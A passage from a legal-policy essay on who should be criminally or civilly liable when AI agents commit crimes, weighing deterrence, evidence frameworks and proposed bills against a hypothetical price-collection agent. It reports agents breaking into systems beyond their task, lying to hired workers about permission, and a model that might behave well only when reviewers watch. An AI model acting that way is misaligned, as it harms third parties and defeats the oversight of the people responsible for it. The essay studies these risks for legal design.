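In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor accept that nobody, human or artificial, deserves punishment in such cases, and propose to deter AI systems through a scheme separate from criminal law. Economists have long modelled offenders as people who break the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Few people calculate this way, but Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an AI system can, and that it will weigh a penalty against the gain even though it cannot feel guilt.

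In the earlier invented training example, the expected penalty would have to cancel the shortcut's average advantage of half a point. If reviewers catch 5% of shortcuts, the model must lose about 9 points each time they catch one, as well as the points it would have earned. If they catch only 1%, it must lose about 49 as well as those points.

Fines on people could affect the same calculation. Lagioia and Sartor describe a user who gives a trading agent a pot of money to increase and deducts from it any fine the user has to pay for the agent's fraud. An agent that maximises the pot would then avoid fraud if the fines were large enough.

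However, a penalty of this kind discourages a system from getting caught, so a model that can tell when reviewers are watching may learn to behave well only then. A language model also may not maximise anything after training, in which case a later fine might not affect it at all. The idea still offers good advice about how to train a model, but that advice is for its developers.

*AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law that is expected to produce a book in 2027 or 2028, combines deterrence with a new legal category between persons and things. Like a young child, an AI agent could commit a crime intentionally without deserving blame. But people can intervene in an AI agent's decisions beforehand by building in a mechanism that makes it comply with the law. Courts could punish only the humans who failed to build in such a mechanism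 or who carelessly delegated to the agent.

The comparison with children fairly describes how these agents behave. It is less obvious what a new category would add if courts can still punish only humans, since a court can judge a careless developer without it. The category could help with rules that require a human go-between, such as Australia's innocent agent provision and India's rule on instigation. If a statute treated AI agents like children for these purposes, both provisions would cover a user who deliberately set an agent to commit a crime. Such a statute would make no difference in the price-collection case, because nobody there wanted a crime committed.

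### What there would be to punish

Krook considers making AI agents responsible for their own crimes and rejects the idea as impractical. The first practical difficulty is identifying the offender, which could be the underlying model, the particular agent running at the time, or the whole product, including its standing instructions and filters. In the Hugging Face attack, there would have been hundreds of candidate agents. An agent that worked for an hour would also usually have stopped running long before a trial.

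Hallevy has compared deleting an AI system to the death penalty and taking it out of use for a fixed period to imprisonment. Both comparisons fail because a developer can restore a deleted model from a backup, and a suspended model loses no part of its life. Deleting every copy would also shut down other agents running on the same model that had done nothing wrong, and it would be impossible if the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

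Retraining would be more useful, but it is like repairing a faulty product, and a court can order the developer to do it without convicting the model. Whoever pays the AI's bills would also end up paying its fine. Gervais and Nay make this point against Hallevy and add that a system nobody can punish, deter or shame is a poor candidate for blame.

The possibility that AI systems have experiences makes punishing them harder to defend. Punishment cannot hurt a model that has no interests, but if each running copy has interests of its own, deleting every copy for what one did would punish the others for something they did not do.

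### The AI's conduct as evidence about people

A court can examine what an AI system was trying to do without putting the system on trial. Gervais and Nay ask separately whether an AI is a person, whose intention its conduct should be taken to express, and how regulation, insurance and compensation should deal with the harm. Under their approach, a human or a company is always responsible.

They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

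- how far the system acted on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing its objective when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the people in it were

The agent in the price-collection case fits the first two factors well because it chose its own method and persisted when the site blocked it. But the competitor did not rely on the agent, and checking prices is not a high-risk activity. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

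The factor about explanation should not apply in a criminal trial. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against defendants who cannot explain their own systems, or accept weaker evidence linking a design choice to the harm. That may be fair in a dispute about who pays, but in a prosecution it would count a gap in the state's evidence against the accused.

Operational Agency, Mukherjee and Chang's framework, relies more on evidence that an investigator can find. It treats the AI system's goals, as they appear in its reward scheme and training data, as indirect evidence of human intent. Similarly, it treats the system's ability to predict outcomes, including any warnings it logged, as indirect evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as indirect evidence of care.

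These features can support different conclusions. After a collision in October 2023, a driverless taxi made by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it while pulling over. Its sensors had tracked her, but the software misclassified the collision. Pulling over was a harmless goal, so the evidence of fault lay in the design of the safety routine.

Mukherjee and Chang also draw a causal graph of who influenced whom. Each person, company and AI system is a point on the graph, and an arrow between two points represents an influence such as a design choice or an instruction. A court would give each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight based on the three proxies. Only the people and companies on the graph can be liable, not the AI systems.

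In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy if it rewarded speed above legality, ignored its own test reports and relied on a blocklist that was easy to get round. The user's arrow is light, especially if the product never reveals that it has created other agents. It would be heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

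The price-collection case has a similar structure, and the table gives a plausible version of its graph.

| Arrow | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to agent (design and release) | Its rules forbade the behaviour, but its tests had found it in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks | Heavy if it ignored the result, moderate if it warned customers and was working on a fix |
| Firm to agent (instruction) | It asked only for prices | Light |
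| Firm to agent (access and monitoring) | It let the agent work on the internet, perhaps with nobody watching | Light, or moderate if it knew about the test result |
| Agent to competitor's site | It logged in and copied the customer list | None for guilt, because the agent is not a person |

This is a good map for an investigator. It directs attention to the developer, which could have changed the agent's behaviour.

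A heavy arrow does not prove a guilty mind, though, because its weight combines intent, foresight and care. A developer could receive one for poor safeguards alone, which would be evidence of carelessness, but the hacking offences require more. In a criminal trial, the jury would have to consider each element separately and ignore the combined weight. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, where courts often do not need to find a guilty mind.

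The proxy for foresight needs the most caution. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks that its own system could predict, or that its training data described. But a large language model's training data describes practically every crime, so by this reasoning its developer foresaw all of them. A warning in a log that nobody opened may prove negligence, because a careful developer would have known about the danger, but it does not prove that anyone did know. In the price-collection case, the developer's test report is much better evidence of foresight than anything the agent could predict, because someone at the company presumably read it.

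## How the offences could be rewritten

The developer's test report could prove recklessness or negligence, but the main hacking offences require an intention to gain access. Legislators who want to make the developer criminally liable therefore have to change the offence, and their options differ mainly in what replaces that intention.

### Extending hacking law to operators and developers

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to people who operate or develop AI agents. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. LaCasse writes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they have announced plans to introduce it, which fits the wording of Hawley's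 press release as carried by Targeted News Service. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

The case a prosecutor would have to prove against an operator depends on what "knowingly" applies to. Mills describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes one who knows that the agent will recklessly cause it. Almost every operator fits the first description, because people know when they are running an agent, but hardly any fits the second. Both descriptions apply "recklessly" to the agent, which cannot be reckless in the legal sense. A court would probably ask whether the operator was reckless, but the bill would be better if it expressly required that.

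The prosecution would have to prove that a developer failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, and that it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Large developers measure their models' hacking ability and often publish the scores, so the case would nearly always be about the safeguards. The words "reason to know" make this close to a negligence offence. Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design and deployment two days before the announcement, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The choice between negligence and recklessness matters most for a developer that never tested its model.

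The bill could cover the price-collection case. The CFAA counts the cost of investigating a break-in as "loss", so if the bill keeps that definition, it would not matter that the agent only copied the customer list. The bill would not cover crimes outside the CFAA, such as insider trading by an agent. 葉 adds that state attorneys general, as well as the federal one, could bring cases. States enforce some federal statutes through civil suits, but the Justice Department normally handles federal prosecutions, so the drafters would need to separate the two roles.

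Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time. Hawley treats an agent as a product whose makers should be held responsible for reckless design. Roll Call notes that this puts him at odds with President Trump and much of his own party, and two Republican senators at his hearing stressed competition with China instead. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the CFAA might not help because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could avoid naming AI by covering anyone who supplies software that breaks into computers, but the offence would then also cover anyone who wrote an ordinary program with a bad bug.

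### Strict liability for known risks

Krook would remove the fault element for some risks. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge, and a separate, intent-based offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. Developers would have corporate governance duties and face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

Under strict liability in its ordinary sense, a prosecutor would have to prove that the user ran the agent, that it did the forbidden act, and that people generally knew agents might do so. The user's own knowledge and precautions would not matter. This would catch careless users whom the present hacking offences miss. But "common knowledge" is an imprecise test. By the autumn of 2026, anyone who followed technology news knew that agents sometimes break into computers, but the owner of a small firm may well not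 have known.

English judges have long resisted this kind of offence. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who, without her knowledge, smoked cannabis there. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because courts presume that Parliament does not mean to criminalise people who have done nothing blameworthy. Parliament can override that presumption with clear words, but it should have a good reason.

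Krook's proposal is hardest to defend when applied to the workers. The man offered $15 to log in to the competitor's site knows less than anyone else involved, and he cannot inspect the agent or read its instructions. If everybody knows that agents sometimes lie about permission, strict liability would make him guilty even though he believed a plausible story.

The bypassing offence is easier to justify, since a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard has made a choice that a court can judge. It would need an exception for research, because companies and government institutes routinely bypass safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals do. 葉 mentions, for example, that the British security company Mindgard got round the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information from it.

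Krook's discussion of *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, includes a narrower version. Developers would have a duty to build agents that comply with the law, and deployers would be strictly liable only if they used an agent that did not. It would be hard to decide which agents comply, since even the best ones in Gray Swan's tests occasionally cheated.

### Creating a danger

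Dangerous driving is an offence even if the driver hits nobody. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to release or run an AI agent in a way that creates a serious and unjustified risk of a listed harm. The prosecution would not have to prove that the harm occurred, but it would have to prove the risk and, if the offence required recklessness, that the accused knew about it.

An endangerment offence would remove one of the main obstacles to prosecuting the developer, which knew that some break-ins would happen but not which ones. The charge would concern the whole risk, so prosecutors would not have to link the developer's knowledge to the break-in at the competitor's site.

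Such offences already exist for physical danger. The *Model Penal Code* punishes recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case, the Science Museum in London had not properly maintained a cooling system in which the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease could grow. The Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached the street.

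An offence of this kind may soon cover chatbots. Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would punish anyone who makes a chatbot available knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of encouraging suicide or imminent violence. The bill had reached the Senate's calendar by May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2026).

The Singapore Academy of Law's 2021 report on criminal liability, robotics and AI finds existing law largely adequate where someone deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime, and concentrates on harm that nobody intended. Its options include giving AI systems legal personality, creating an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a program once it has begun to cause harm, and borrowing the model of workplace safety law. The workplace safety model is the most useful for AI agents. Singapore's workplace safety statute puts duties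 on the makers and suppliers of machinery as well as on employers, so an AI version could give developers and deployers separate duties suited to what each can control.

An endangerment offence would probably not cover the firm, because its single blocked task created only a small risk of fairly minor harm. It might not cover the developer either if, like most offences of this kind, it were limited to death and injury. The offence should punish releasing a system without responding reasonably to a bad test result, because punishing the result itself would discourage testing. In a case like OpenAI's, the charge would concern the quality of the sandbox.

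### Failing to prevent an agent's crime

Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence for fraud, and can defend themselves by proving they had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

A legislator could list the acts that the offence covers, such as getting past an access control without permission or deleting someone else's data. The prosecutor would prove that an agent had done one of these things while working for the company, or while running on its model, and the company would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. This would be simpler than adapting the existing tests. Adding AI agents to these statutes would not be enough, because the prosecution must first prove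 that a person associated with the company committed the underlying crime, and an agent is not a person. Borrowing India's section 46 test would not help either, because it depends on the owner's knowledge, and the owner may know nothing.

This design separates developers that a rule based on the agent's apparent intention would treat alike. In the earlier example, the careful developer that cut its break-in rate to 0.1% would have a good defence to each remaining break-in, while the one that did nothing about the 3% rate would have no defence. An AI developer can also rerun its tests in court, which is better evidence than the training manuals and other paperwork that critics of the bribery offence worry companies will produce in response to it.

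The design does not cover individuals, so it would not by itself satisfy those who want executives imprisoned. It could also miss small deployers if it copied the threshold in the fraud offence, which applies only to organisations that meet two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The firm in the price-collection case would then be exempt. The design has some academic support from the Max Planck project, which would punish people who fail to build a mechanism for legal compliance into an agent. Florida's proposed offence would cover many of the same companies. Businesses can fairly complain that the defence reverses the usual burden of proof, although they hold the relevant records.

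### Duties to report and contain

A driver who damages a parked car commits an offence by leaving without giving his details, even if the collision was not his fault. A reporting duty for AI incidents would work the same way. The prosecution would have to prove that an incident of a listed kind had happened, that the company knew about it, and that the company either failed to report it in time or destroyed the records. The prosecution would not have to explain why the agent acted as it did or show that anybody was to blame for the incident.

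The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, contains duties of both kinds. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The duty to preserve the model would have helped investigators in the Hugging Face case, since METR could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack.

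Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that used $100 million of computing power, and that it would let the government pause or shut down dangerous systems. The penalties are financial and could reach $20 million a day. A legislator who wanted to threaten prison would have to add an offence, preferably for deliberate concealment.

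If the law had required companies to tell victims within 72 hours of discovering a break-in, Anthropic would roughly have complied after the 2026 intrusions, since it sent its notices three days after finding its incidents. OpenAI would have been almost four weeks late in telling the Australian agency about the Medicare breach. But OpenAI had taken even longer to document the breach, and a limit that runs from discovery would not shorten that delay. It would also give companies a reason not to look for breaches. The law would therefore also need to require monitoring or regular searches of the logs. An off switch would depend on detection too, since OpenAI could not have stopped an attack that it did not know was happening.

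Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device designed to let officials unlock private messages, and it failed after researchers found flaws. The comparison gives some reason not to give the government power over a switch, which hackers might then try to use, but little reason not to require a company to be able to stop its own agents.

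### An authorised company in place of the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Ministers may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, commits no offence through the way it drives. The user loses that protection if the vehicle signals them to take over and they do not respond despite having enough time.

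Under the Act, if the car runs a red light, the regulator can order the company to fix the fault, fine it or withdraw its authorisation, but the company is not guilty of running the light. The Act therefore does not quite move the driver's criminal liability to the company, although people sometimes describe it that way. The company is criminally liable mainly when it gives the authorities false information about safety or withholds it, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. A prosecutor then has to prove that the company was dishonest or silent about a risk, which is much easier than proving that an engineer intended a crash.

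For AI agents, this model would protect the nearest human, such as the hospital nurse who approves 400 actions a day. It would also make it a crime to hide a bad test result from the regulator, which is better than criminalising the result itself. But the Act depends on vehicles being at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that everyone roughly understands. No comparable standard exists for an agent that does tasks as different as collecting prices and drafting contracts. A legislature could start with narrower uses, such as agents that make payments or change prescriptions. The British government announced in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how well it works.

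### The price-collection case under each design

The table assumes that the owner asked only for prices and knew nothing of the 3% rate.

| Design | The firm | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Probably not guilty | Guilty if its safeguards were unreasonable |
| Krook's strict liability | Guilty if the risk was common knowledge | Probably not guilty, because one stolen customer list is neither a public harm nor a systemic risk |
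| Endangerment | Not guilty | Guilty if the offence covers data theft and it released the model without a reasonable response to the test |
| Failure to prevent | Guilty unless it supervised the agent reasonably or is small enough to be exempt | Guilty unless it proves reasonable procedures |
| Reporting and containment | Guilty only if it found out and kept quiet | The same, or if it could not stop the agent |
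| Automated Vehicles Act model | Not guilty if it used the agent as authorised | Regulatory penalties, and guilty of an offence if it hid the 3% rate |

Krook's design gives the oddest result, because the firm would be guilty and the company that could have retrained the model probably would not. Most of the other designs put the pressure on the developer, as they should.

### Criminal or civil law

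Each of these designs would convict someone who did not want a crime committed, and some lawyers think this alone makes criminal law the wrong choice. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes an AI trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders) is legal, and does a great deal of it. No human knew, so at worst someone was negligent, and making people criminally liable for the agent's act raises due process concerns. American courts do allow some convictions of this kind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem. But he was fined only $250, and a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify on that basis.

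Vagueness is a particular problem for the Hawley and Murphy bill. A developer cannot easily predict what a jury will consider a reasonable safeguard, especially when the technology changes every few months. One solution is for the offence to refer to published standards. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards and best practices for securing agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Following them could be a defence, but it should not be a complete one, because standards go out of date.

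A British case supports the fear that prosecutions will discourage disclosure. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, discovered that bribes had been paid and reported itself to the police. Prosecutors still charged it with failing to prevent bribery, and a jury convicted it in 2018. By then the company had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. An AI developer's lawyers would conclude that reporting an offence may not protect the company from prosecution. A law could reduce this deterrent by barring prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the company that made it, while still punishing false reports and failure to report.

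Civil liability avoids most of these difficulties, and it does not require a jury to decide what anyone intended. Under the invented figures used earlier, a developer that had to compensate every victim would owe $6 million. If it spent $1 million on retraining and cut the rate to 0.1%, it would owe $200,000, for a total cost of $1.2 million. The developer would therefore save $4.8 million by retraining the model.

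In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The bill covers developers and deployers in separate sections (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that it would set back American AI and the economy. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). That would help the competitor, which never bought anything from the developer. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm also suggested letting victims of AI agents sue under the CFAA, with strict liability for serious injury or death.

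Regulation is another option. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed said the Federal Trade Commission could treat hacking by a company's agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have proposed independent audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits are weaker than a licence, which a regulator can withdraw, but they need less administration.

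Civil liability works only if victims know they are victims. If one in ten discovers the break-in and sues, the developer that does nothing expects to pay $600,000, which is less than the cost of retraining. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, so one in ten may not be far-fetched. The risk that victims never find out is the best reason to keep a role for criminal law. Managers cannot treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as a company can with damages. Prison is also a fair penalty for someone who knows that an agent has broken into a stranger's computers and decides not to tell anyone. Damages and a regulator's order would usually be enough for a careless developer that reports promptly and pays for the harm.
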